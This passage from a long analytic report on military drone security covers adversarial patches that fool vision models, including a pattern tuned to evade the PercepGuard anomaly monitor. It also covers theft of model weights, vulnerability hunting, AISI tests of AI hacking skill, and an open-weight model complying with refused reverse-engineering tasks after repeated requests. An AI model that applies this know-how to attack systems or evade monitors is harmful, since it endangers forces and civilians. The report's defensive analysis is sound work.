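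These figures warrant caution. The outdoor measurements may date from 2021, because the table that reports them cites Du and colleagues. A lower score does not always mean that the detector misses the car. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof was enough to cause much of the drop in the detector's average precision, a measure of overall accuracy. The random pattern cut it from 56 to 20 per cent, and the designed pattern cut it to 6 per cent.

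Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared each adversarial roof decal with an ordinary one of the same size and used only colours their printer could produce. In simulation, the decals had little effect on models that draw boxes around vehicles, adding at most 2.6 percentage points to the failure rate. They had more effect on models that mark out a vehicle pixel by pixel. Against one of these, with the camera almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up and 4 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres.

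The researchers then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to match. All 21 trials within the simulated range of heights failed. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3 per cent, which is at least as high as their simulation had predicted. They warn against treating this as a result for full-size vehicles outdoors.

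Their study also helps to explain why patches work less well than hoped. They designed one pattern for a single image and another for every vehicle, height and placement, ignoring the limits of printing for both. On the parts of the vehicle that the pattern did not cover, the single-image pattern removed 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels from the model's output, and the general one removed 6.5 per cent. A thief with stolen weights can easily produce a single-image pattern, but does not know in advance what image the drone's camera will record.

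Camera movement also makes these attacks less reliable. In simulations by Phute and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 78 per cent of cases against a fixed camera looking down, but in only 20 per cent against a camera flying over. One pattern hid a car from the fixed camera in all nine kinds of weather, but the detector usually found the car once the camera moved. None of the patterns they tested, including those designed by others, hid the car throughout a moving view. A strike drone's view changes all the way to its target. A patch that fails at 60 metres might work at 25, but by then there is little time left to divert the drone.

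Higher success rates tend to come from easier tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100 per cent success rate, but for camouflage projected onto model cars and photographed with a phone held close to the projector's line of sight. One finding does favour an attacker who faces drones. In the simulations of *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), camouflage worked better from higher viewing angles because the tyres, which help a detector recognise a car, were out of sight.

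### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who lacks the weights can design the pattern against a substitute, either a free model that does a similar job or one they train themselves, and hope that the pattern also works on the real target. This is called transfer, and it works to some extent because models trained for the same task often respond to similar features.

Xie and colleagues measured how much less effective a pattern is against models it wasn't designed for. They scored each pattern by how often it shrank the tracking box, averaged over stricter and looser tests. Their best design scored 54 per cent against the model it was built for and 4 per cent against others. An earlier design that looked roughly like a standing person transferred better, falling from 34 to 13 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues had less consistent results with two related models. A decal designed for the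 first model raised its failure rate by 15 percentage points and the second's by 3, while a decal designed for the second raised both rates by about 6.

An attack that transfers poorly to unfamiliar models can still work against some of them. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrellas on three commercial drones whose models they had never seen, flying each drone ten times. In six flights, the person-like pattern drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres away to within 9 metres, about the range of a net gun, but it never made the drone crash. It crashed a DJI Neo in six flights and a HoverAir in eight, but these drones follow people at only about 2 metres. None of the other patterns worked.

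When the researchers knew the model, they pulled the drone within 9 metres every time. They carried the drone by hand in those trials, for safety, so the results are not directly comparable with those from trials where they did not know the model. Stolen weights would spare an attacker much of the guesswork, and stolen code would also let them test attacks against the drone's defences in advance. PercepGuard, a program that raises an alarm when a tracked object moves unnaturally, detected the basic umbrella attack about 61 per cent of the time. After the researchers adjusted the pattern to evade PercepGuard, it detected the attack 2.8 per cent of the time.

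None of these studies attacked a military model or used stolen weights. A military drone may combine several sensors or follow its target from much further away, and either would make a printed pattern less useful.

### A store of code to search

A thief who searches stolen source code for flaws may also find passwords or access keys that programmers left in the files, and using these is quicker than exploiting a flaw. The files also list the free software components the program uses and their versions, so the thief can watch for newly published flaws in them.

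Stolen model weights lose value to an attacker when the owner retrains the model, but the code that reads mission files or radio messages may stay the same for years. An old copy of that code can therefore be nearly as useful as a new one.

### How the weights get out

The most direct way to steal model weights is through the developer's network. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by RAND, an American research organisation, describes 38 ways to steal them. These fall into nine categories, which include running unauthorised code and misusing existing credentials, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. North Korean hackers have done both at defence firms. Even at large AI companies, researchers sometimes keep weights on their own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

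An attacker can also submit inputs to the model, record the outputs and work back towards the weights. The simple linear model described above has 10,000 weights and perhaps one added constant, so 10,001 well-chosen images with exact scores would reveal all of them. Modern networks are far more complicated, so an attacker usually trains a substitute on the outputs, which imitates the model without having the same weights. Both methods require a version of the model that accepts images and returns outputs, such as an online demonstration or a working drone placed in front of a screen. The owner can hide the scores and limit the number of inputs, at some inconvenience to honest users.

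An enemy can also recover a drone and extract the model from its onboard computer. If the storage is unencrypted, the enemy can copy its contents, find the model file and work out its format. If it is encrypted, the enemy has to find the key or read the weights from memory while the model is running. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker could buy a drone of the same type and reverse-engineer it to obtain the model. They cite progress in this kind of reverse engineering but did not try it themselves. Their umbrella would also help an enemy capture a drone in working order.

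Because every aircraft carries a copy, a supplier may guard its servers perfectly and still lose the weights on the first day of fighting.

### Does theft make a capable weapon?

The best-known evidence that North Korea copies foreign drones is that its Saetbyol-4 reconnaissance drone resembles the American Global Hawk and its Saetbyol-9 combat drone resembles the American Reaper. According to DroneXL, a drone news site, satellite images show that North Korea built seven new hangars in 2024, each large enough for either Saetbyol model. State media say that Kim Jong Un watched drone tests in March and September 2025 and called for unmanned equipment and AI to take top priority.

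The link between theft and these aircraft is an inference, since North Korea could have copied their shape from photographs. The break-ins at European drone firms that ESET described began in late March 2025, too late to explain aircraft that already existed. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, say that the Saetbyol drones "are not clones" and do not appear to carry advanced equipment like that of the American models. DroneXL reports that they lack comparable sensors, satellite communications and engines. North Korea's success with the airframes is weak evidence of whether it could use a stolen AI model.

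Battlefield experience could help North Korea more. Its troops fighting for Russia in the Kursk region suffered heavy losses to Ukrainian drones. They have seen which weapons work, and they may have had access to wreckage. Lazarus attacked a company whose drones these troops may have faced, so the hackers may have been looking for designs that soldiers had recommended, but no public document confirms this. No one has publicly shown that North Korea has run a stolen military AI model on a drone.

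Know-how is harder to steal than files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that AI design knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so nobody can isolate it as a single file. This makes it harder to protect, because a thief can pick up part of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. But a thief who takes only the weights may not know why the model works, how to correct it or how to train its successor, because they lack the original pictures, the labels and the record of failed attempts. The stolen copy then falls further behind with each update from the front.

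These obstacles protect the owner mainly against copying. Someone who only wants to deceive the model or find flaws in the code does not need the drone's chips, its sensors or a factory. Woo and Lee ran their experiments on a single gaming graphics card. Even a state unable to build a rival drone could use the stolen files to prepare for encountering the original.

### Protecting the weights

The owner can encrypt the weights and keep the key in a protected chip from which software cannot read it. A thief who copies the drone's storage then cannot use the weights. But the drone must decrypt them to run the model without outside help, so a skilled laboratory with an intact aircraft may be able to recover them from memory or from the chip. Encryption also makes each drone more expensive and harder to repair, because a technician cannot simply move a storage card to a new computer, and it prevents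 the drone from flying if the key fails to load.

A drone can also erase its weights when it falls into enemy hands. Erasing only the decryption key is faster and has the same effect. However, capture is hard to detect. A lost radio link is a poor signal, since drones such as the Shrike must keep working when jammed. A sensor that detects an opened case stops working once the battery is flat. Designers can avoid that problem by holding the key only in memory that loses its contents without power, but somebody must then load a key before every flight. Any of these triggers will sometimes disable a working drone by mistake.

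Keeping fewer copies of the weights leaves fewer places to guard. The owner can store the weights centrally and make engineers work on them there, though this slows the engineers down. The approach works better for a large language model in a data centre than for a weapon. An army with 50,000 drones has 50,000 copies, and it can reduce the risk only by loading each drone with just the models its mission requires.

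Limits on outgoing bandwidth protect small models less well than large ones. At one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to send out a terabyte of weights, which gives the defenders time to notice. At the same rate, the thief can send out a 50-megabyte model, a plausible size for a small drone, in under a minute. A limit tight enough to slow that theft would also stop engineers from sharing ordinary files.

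Nevo and colleagues grouped protections into five security levels according to the attacker each should stop. According to the FAR.AI talk, level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to protect an organisation that is a nation state's top target. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes the recommended measures as preliminary benchmarks in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

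Later work has concentrated on level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a first version of detailed requirements for resisting the world's most capable cyber organisations, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach that level, which suggests that it is still a goal. RAND's 2026 study adds five matching levels for design knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it.

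A drone supplier can use these levels to decide which attackers to try to stop. The levels suit its office and servers fairly well, but the level 5 standard is written for data centres, and data centre rules don't protect a drone that lands in enemy territory. Small firms like those North Korea has repeatedly broken into would also struggle to pay for the higher levels.

### After a theft

An owner who discovers a theft should first replace every key, password and certificate that the thief could have reached. Signing keys are the most urgent, because a thief who has one could make a false update look genuine. Replacing them is slow, since each drone must also be updated to reject the old key, and drones in storage or at the front may not connect for weeks. The owner should also tell every customer who uses the same software about the theft, including foreign forces.

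*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on an expert workshop, explains that fixing a weakness in an AI model may require costly retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, or may be impossible. It also notes that an attack that works on one version of a model often fails on another. Retraining may therefore spoil an attack the thief has prepared, even if the owner does not know what the attack is.

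A model that replaces a stolen one may share its weaknesses, especially if the owner trains it on the same pictures. The owner can check by designing visual patterns that fool the stolen model and trying them on the replacement. If they still work, the owner needs new training data, a different model structure or a second sensor. Giving different units different models would also stop one pattern from working everywhere, but every extra model needs its own testing and support.

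Until the replacement is ready, commanders should assume that the enemy has tested against the stolen version. They can change the settings exposed in the code, such as search times and confidence limits, and require a person to confirm targets that the model previously selected on its own. They may also have to accept some known weaknesses, because grounding the fleet could do more harm than having a drone deceived occasionally.

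## How attackers search code for exploitable flaws

A thief who wants to sabotage a drone rather than copy it must find a flaw in its software that the owner has not fixed. The thief can read the source code, scan it with automated tools, feed the program faulty input, take apart the compiled program, or study what the maker's updates changed. Defenders use the same methods, and AI models now help both sides.

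### Reading and scanning source code

People who search code for flaws usually start where outside data comes in. In a ground control station, that means the parts that open mission files, receive radio messages and fetch updates. They follow the data through the program and check what the programmer assumed about it. For example, if a mission file is labeled as containing 20 waypoints but actually contains 200, a program that reserves memory for 20 and copies all 200 will overwrite whatever lies next to the reserved memory. Finding such a mistake takes skill and time, but it can be done without access to a drone.

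Attackers can also find mistakes that never make a program crash by reading its code. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a flaw in a web-based administration tool that let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check, because a programmer had written a fixed exception into the code. A tool that detects crashes would have missed the flaw, because the program kept running normally.

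Static analysis tools examine code without running it. A common kind marks where outside data enters and which operations hostile data could make dangerous, such as running a command. It then looks for unchecked paths from those entry points to those operations. These tools can cover millions of lines, including code that rarely runs. But they can only approximate which paths occur in practice, so they raise many false alarms that somebody has to sort through.

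### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program many malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer starts with valid samples, alters some of their bytes and runs the program on the result. If an altered input makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Over millions of runs, the inputs reach code deeper in the program.

The attacker needs a working copy of the program, plenty of computing time and a harness, which is a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the part under test. Source code makes this easier because the attacker can write a harness for any function and build the program with extra checks that stop it at the first faulty memory access. Without those checks, the program may continue after the error and crash much later, or not at all.

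Fuzzers are less effective when an input has to meet an exact condition. If a drone accepts only messages with a correct 32-bit checksum, a random guess will pass about once in 4.3 billion tries. An attacker with the source code can switch off the check in their own test copy and calculate the right checksum afterwards.

### Working from the compiled program

Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions from its compiled form. Compiling usually discards the programmers' comments and many of the names they gave to variables and functions. A decompiler can turn the program back into something like source code, but a person then has to work out what each part does. The attacker needs only a copy of the program and a way past any encryption. The copy may come from a captured drone or an update file.

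AI is making this work much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a 12-hour reverse-engineering puzzle in roughly 10 minutes, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. If models do as well on drone software, attackers who steal source code will have less of an advantage over those who have only recovered a wrecked drone.

Attackers can also compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed. A comparison tool matches up the identical parts, and the attacker reads the parts that differ, since one of them probably contains the fix. The flaw still exists on every machine without the update. Someone who has stolen a code repository may not need the tool, because the repository's change history often includes the reason for each change.

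Stolen source code helps attackers most with manual code reading and static analysis, and it also helps considerably with fuzzing. It makes most reverse engineering unnecessary, although the thief would still want to check that the drones in service run the stolen version.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

A crash shows that a flaw exists, but an exploit must also produce a result the attacker wants. Many modern systems load programs at random memory addresses and block data from running as instructions, so an attacker who can overwrite memory may still need a second flaw that reveals those addresses. An exploit that works on a replica can also fail on the real drone if the version, settings or hardware differ. The attacker must also deliver the exploit, for instance by getting an operator to load the malformed mission file.

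RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study of about 200 zero-days, found that developers took a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable vulnerability into a fully functioning exploit. Drone software may take longer, because the attacker needs the right onboard computer to test on. But a saboteur may not need full control, because crashing the flight software at the wrong moment could bring the drone down unless it restarts quickly enough.

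### Why one missed flaw can be enough

The defender has to remove every serious flaw, while the attacker needs only one. Suppose that a program contains N serious flaws, that the defender removes each with probability d, and that the attacker finds each with probability a. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds a given flaw still in place with probability a(1 − d). The chance that this happens for none of the N flaws is (1 − a(1 − d))^N, so the attacker is left with at least one with probability

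1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

If a program has 50 flaws, and the defender removes 90 per cent of them while the attacker can find 10 per cent, each flaw has a 1 per cent chance of being missed by the defender and found by the attacker. The attacker's chance of finding at least one remaining flaw is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. If the defender removes 99 per cent, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Removing four or five more flaws on average therefore cuts the risk to about an eighth.

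The amount of code also matters. With 500 flaws and a defender who removes 90 per cent, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one that the defender missed. This is a reason to leave unused features and borrowed components out of a drone's software. The attacker's chance of a working exploit is lower than these figures, because many flaws can't be exploited. If only one in ten of the flaws the attacker finds is usable, the 39 per cent falls to about 5 per cent.

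Nobody outside the suppliers knows these numbers for a real military system, and the suppliers may not know them either. The formula is useful for seeing which changes matter most, but it is a poor guide to the actual risk.

### When both sides find the same flaws

Independence between the flaws the attacker finds and those the defender removes is a strong assumption, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose that half of the 50 flaws are easy to find and half are hard. The attacker finds 19 per cent of the easy ones and 1 per cent of the hard ones, while the defender removes 99 per cent of the easy ones and 81 per cent of the hard ones. The averages are still 10 and 90 per cent, but the attacker's chance of having found at least one flaw that the defender hasn't removed drops from 39 to 9 per cent, because the defender has removed nearly everything the attacker could find.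 If the attacker instead finds 1 per cent of the easy flaws and 19 per cent of the hard ones, and the defender's rates stay the same, the chance rises to 60 per cent.

Researchers have studied this overlap by counting how often a second party finds a flaw that somebody already knew about. RAND estimated that others discover only about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile of zero-days within a year and 40 per cent within 14 years, according to CyberScoop. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, objected in The Intercept (2017) that RAND should have compared the stockpile with those of other exploit sellers, because people who look for flaws to attack with want different kinds from people who report them for a reward.

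*Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, found more overlap. A second party found 12.57 per cent of flaws in the Chrome browser within 60 days, and the rate across all the software studied reached 19.6 per cent in 2016. An earlier study by Andy Ozment put the rate at 8 per cent for flaws reported to Microsoft, according to CyberScoop.

Even at the highest of these rates, 20 per cent a year, an attacker who holds three zero-days faces less than a 1 per cent chance that others will find all three within the year. The studies covered widely used software, much of which many people examine. Far fewer people examine a drone's code, so an attacker's discovery may stay secret for longer.

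All this research predates capable AI models. Two parties who run the same model on the same code will probably find more flaws in common than two people working separately, which would favour whoever scans first.

Flaws can also come in groups, because programmers repeat their mistakes. If the 50 flaws formed ten groups of five, and each side found or missed each group as a whole, the 39 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent. But an attacker who succeeded would have five flaws to choose from.

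### What AI added in DARPA's contest

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Systems scored points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program.

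Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Their detection rate was 86 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, a count that Zhang, Park and colleagues later raised to 25 in *SoK* (2026). The average cost was about $152 per successful task. Computing and AI fees for the final totalled $359,000 (DARPA, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*), enough to buy about 180 Shrikes.

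Older methods could have produced many of these results. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs and triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in programs written in C, a language common in drones, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. However, they ran the fuzzing in ideal laboratory conditions, while the contest systems had to handle many programs at once.

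Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this largely to the language models, which worked out file formats from the source code and wrote inputs that passed complicated checks. The models failed on a flaw behind several steps of encryption and encoding, apparently because small errors added up.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, 15 of them in tasks that pointed the system to a recent change in the code. This suggests that models would also be good at comparing versions of a program to find what a patch fixed, although in the contest the change had introduced the flaw rather than removed it.

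The final ranking is less informative about AI, because the winner scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up mostly by keeping its system running. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two rival systems.

DARPA required the teams to publish their systems, so attackers can get them too. The systems were hard to use at first because each depended on the contest's cloud servers. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed that obstacle in *OSS-CRS* with a public framework that runs on local computers. They moved the winning system to it and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

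All of these systems worked from source code. An earlier DARPA contest, held from 2014 to 2016, used compiled programs. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the later contest's winning system, points out that those programs were simplified and ran on an artificial computer design. Neither contest shows how well AI can search the compiled software of a real drone.

### Britain's tests of newer models

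The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested much more capable models since then. It gives them short puzzles that each require one skill, such as reverse engineering or writing an exploit, and simulated networks to break into from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year earlier no model had solved any.

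Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in 2 of 10 and did slightly better than Mythos on expert puzzles. According to The Decoder, AISI took this as a sign that the improvement was not confined to one company's model.

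*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation that includes industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10. Such equipment is more like a drone than an office computer is, because its software moves physical machinery.

These networks were easy targets because they contained deliberate vulnerabilities, they had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI gave it stronger security and planted no route into it. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research section.

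AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity test in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested those theories and wrote their own tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

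The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a shortcut to protected services, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

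For a drone supplier, Zero Energy is most relevant to the security of its offices, where attackers could steal the code. The test did not involve drone software, but the models found weaknesses that nobody had planted and worked out how to use them, as an attacker with a stolen codebase would have to do.

The developers also make strong claims about their tools' ability to find flaws. Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful for general release and offered it to selected software providers and financial institutions so they could look for weaknesses first. According to Hindustan Times' *Hackers are running riot with AI. Its makers want to cash in*, OpenAI's technology recently identified a set of vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used in much of the web. Google says its Big Sleep agent finds flaws and another tool, CodeMender, fixes them.

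These companies have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. OpenAI's finance chief expects cybersecurity to become a "huge business" for the firm, and Anthropic told prospective investors it was among its most important near-term opportunities. AISI's results support the general claim that the models are now good at cyberattacks. They do not show how many of a program's flaws a model misses, which matters more to someone deciding whether a drone is ready for service.

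### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how people use their most capable models and block those who misuse them. They cannot do this when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers. A sanctioned state such as North Korea could therefore use an open-weight model to search stolen code without any foreign company seeing its questions or the code.

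AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 puzzles, some suited to people with some technical background and others to experts. On the puzzles, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February 2026. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI considers the simulated network results weaker evidence because it tested models on fewer networks than puzzles.

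Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, usually one involving reverse engineering, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. An attempt at a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for the Anthropic models in the comparison.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November. AISI warns that its results do not predict this, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 were unusually large improvements. A state also needs powerful chips to run the largest models, and sanctions make the chips harder to buy, but it can rent computers under false names. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers also get access to closed models through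 resellers and large numbers of automatically registered accounts.

### What North Korea is known to do with AI

The clearest evidence that North Korea uses AI to work on vulnerabilities comes from Google. In May 2026 it reported that the North Korean group Andariel had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check whether sample exploits worked. Google concluded that this gave Andariel a larger stock of reliable exploits than it could have managed without AI. Published vulnerabilities are useful to Andariel because it usually gets in through unpatched servers.

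Google also found a zero-day exploit for the login flaw described above, and it believes someone used AI to develop the exploit. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. The exploit belonged to criminals, and Google did not connect them to North Korea.

The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky had set up software for running language models and collected programs that could help automate attacks and analyse stolen material, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026). A tool for analysing stolen documents could probably also search a stolen codebase, but there are no public reports of Kimsuky doing this.

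A month later, Genians found its first signs that Kimsuky had used an AI coding agent in an attack, according to The Korea Times' *NK hacking group Kimsuky used AI coding agents to create decoys* (2026). The hackers had used the agent to make documents, such as fake insurance bills, to hide the accompanying malware, which is a much simpler task than finding flaws.

Microsoft has seen less use of AI to find flaws. Greg Schlomer, an analyst at the company, said on a Microsoft podcast in March that he did not know of North Korean groups using AI for vulnerability research (Microsoft, 2026). He thought the intelligence-focused groups were too bureaucratic to adopt it quickly, unlike the fake IT workers. In a blog post the same month, Microsoft (2026) said AI helped hackers work faster, but people still chose the targets. HeadTopics' *북한 연계 해킹, 가상자산 탈취·방산기술 유출에 AI 활용* suggests that Microsoft's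 view had changed little by late October.

North Korea probably does more than public evidence shows. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* says Kimsuky ran AI tools locally to evade monitoring. If a group searches stolen code on its own computers, Google and Microsoft have nothing to detect until the group uses what it finds.

### Whether AI favours the defender

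A supplier can scan its code before anyone has a chance to steal it. Its engineers know what the program is supposed to do, can build it with every available check, and can fix the flaws they find. The supplier may also get the best models earlier than an attacker who relies on open-weight ones. If it runs such a model on its code and fixes the flaws that turn up, an attacker who later uses a similar model should find far fewer. Some flaws will remain, since the same model can find different flaws on different runs, so the supplier has to scan repeatedly, and again whenever a better model appears.

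Fixing flaws is harder to automate than finding them. Zhang and colleagues had two AI tools write patches for flaws from the contest. Experts then reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic test, and rejected 38 per cent of one tool's and 46 per cent of the other's. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Even contest systems with good accuracy got 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong. A bad patch in a flight controller could be more dangerous than the original flaw, so people have to check every patch, which takes time.

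AI models are getting better at finding exploitable flaws in code. Hindustan Times reports that the company Collinear AI tested models on both finding and fixing flaws. The best Anthropic model available in September 2026 passed less than half of the tasks, while a new Google model scored 71 per cent in October.

In the formula, AI raises both a and d. If it makes the attacker five times as likely to find each flaw, a rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the defender has to remove 98 per cent of the flaws instead of 90 to keep the risk at 39 per cent. A large supplier that scans every version might do so, but a small drone maker that scans once a year would be worse off than before.

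Two problems are particular to military software. First, a supplier may not be allowed to send secret code to a commercial AI company's servers, and if it has to use an open-weight model on its own machines instead, it loses its lead over the attacker. Second, a four-month lead is of little use to a unit whose drones have missed a year of updates.

### Keeping code secret or publishing it

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a cipher system must not have to be kept secret and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, because soldiers can change a key quickly, while a new system takes years to design. Kerckhoffs's principle suits drones well, since some will certainly land in enemy territory. It requires their software to remain secure after exposure, but does not require anyone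 to publish it.

The case for publishing source code is strongest for software that many drones share. PX4 and MAVLink, which Auterion's products use, are already public, so an outsider who finds a flaw in them can report it and every user can benefit. Public code can also get free scanning from services such as OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects and was the source of the programs in DARPA's final. Buyers can check public code themselves instead of relying on the supplier's word. And as AI makes compiled programs easier to read, keeping their source code secret gives less protection than it used to.

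Accepting code from strangers is a separate risk. In 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a tool included in several versions of Linux, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). An engineer outside the project discovered it while investigating slow logins. A supplier can avoid this risk by publishing its code without accepting outside changes.

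The case for closed code is stronger for the parts that make a drone a weapon. Public review depends on friendly people having a reason to read the code. Many companies depend on a shared autopilot, but few outsiders have a use for software that steers a drone into a vehicle, while the enemy has a strong reason to study it. Publishing such code could therefore help the attacker more than the defender. It would also reveal the drone's tactics, and each public fix would reveal a flaw to the enemy, possibly months before every drone had received the fix.

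Secrecy can at most delay attackers, but delay has some value in a war in which the software improves every week. A supplier can reasonably publish the autopilot, message formats and signature-checking code, and keep targeting and mission behaviour closed. It should still build the closed parts as if the enemy had already read them. Those parts also need paid outside reviewers to do the work that volunteers do for public code, and a small supplier may need its customers to share the cost.

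## How one flaw can reach a whole fleet

An exploit that works on a replica in the attacker's laboratory does no harm until it runs on a military machine. The attacker must then gain enough control of that machine to affect a mission, and repeat this on other machines to affect a fleet. Most flaws fail at one of these stages. The rest are most dangerous when many drones run the same code, because one exploit may then work on all of them.

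### From a foothold to a military effect

In the invented example, an attacker finds a flaw in stolen code that lets a malformed mission file run commands on a ground control station. To use it, the attacker first needs a foothold, meaning one machine inside the military network on which they can run their own commands. They then have to put the file where an operator will load it, perhaps on the server from which the unit copies its missions. The operator has to open it in a version of the program that still has the flaw. The attempt fails if the unit accepts only files signed by its own headquarters, or if a recent update happened to remove the flaw.

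The hidden commands usually run with the same rights as the program that opened the file. On a well-configured station, those rights may let the attacker read the current mission and little else. To get wider access, the attacker needs a stored password, a second flaw, or a trusted connection to another machine. They also have to explore an unfamiliar network without setting off an alarm.

An attacker who gets into a military network still needs authority over the weapons on it. A drone may accept commands only from a station that holds the right cryptographic key, and a command and control platform may let only certain staff officers change its target list. The attacker has to steal the key, take over the open session of someone with that authority, or find a drone that does not check for a key. If a second officer must approve every new target, controlling one officer's computer is not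 enough to add one.

To spread the attack, the attacker needs access to other machines that run the same software version with similar settings. Drones packed in crates cannot be reached until someone switches them on. Each attempt also risks discovery, since a failed exploit may crash the machine and leave a record. To disable a fleet on a particular morning, an attacker has to stay hidden on many machines for days or weeks beforehand, through every update and repair.

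The difficulty of the last stage depends on the effect the attacker wants. Disclosure is the easiest, because an attacker who can already read the unit's mission plans only has to copy them. Stopping drones from flying is a little harder. The attacker could damage a file they need at start-up, for example, but the unit will notice at once and may be able to reinstall the software. To alter targets, the attacker must understand the data format and choose a change that looks plausible to whoever checks it. Takeover is usually the hardest, because the attacker has to send commands to a drone throughout its flight, and jamming at the front that cuts off the operator may also cut off the attacker.

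An attacker with an even chance at each of these five stages would complete all of them about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5) if the stages were independent. In practice they are linked. One administrator's password, or control of an update server, can provide wider access, authority and a means of spreading all at once.

Olejnik writes in *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* that weapons almost certainly contain serious vulnerabilities, but that attackers also need access, which is hard to get. He cites a report from Saint-Cyr, the French army's officer school, which found that weapons have few entry points and use unusual technology. That description fits a fighter jet better than a $2,000 drone with a free autopilot and a commercial computer.

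### The Army memo on a shared command system

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2) is a real example of how weak controls can make several of these stages easier. Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype in 2025, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners, and said the system was working in a field test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo that called for treating the prototype as "very high risk".

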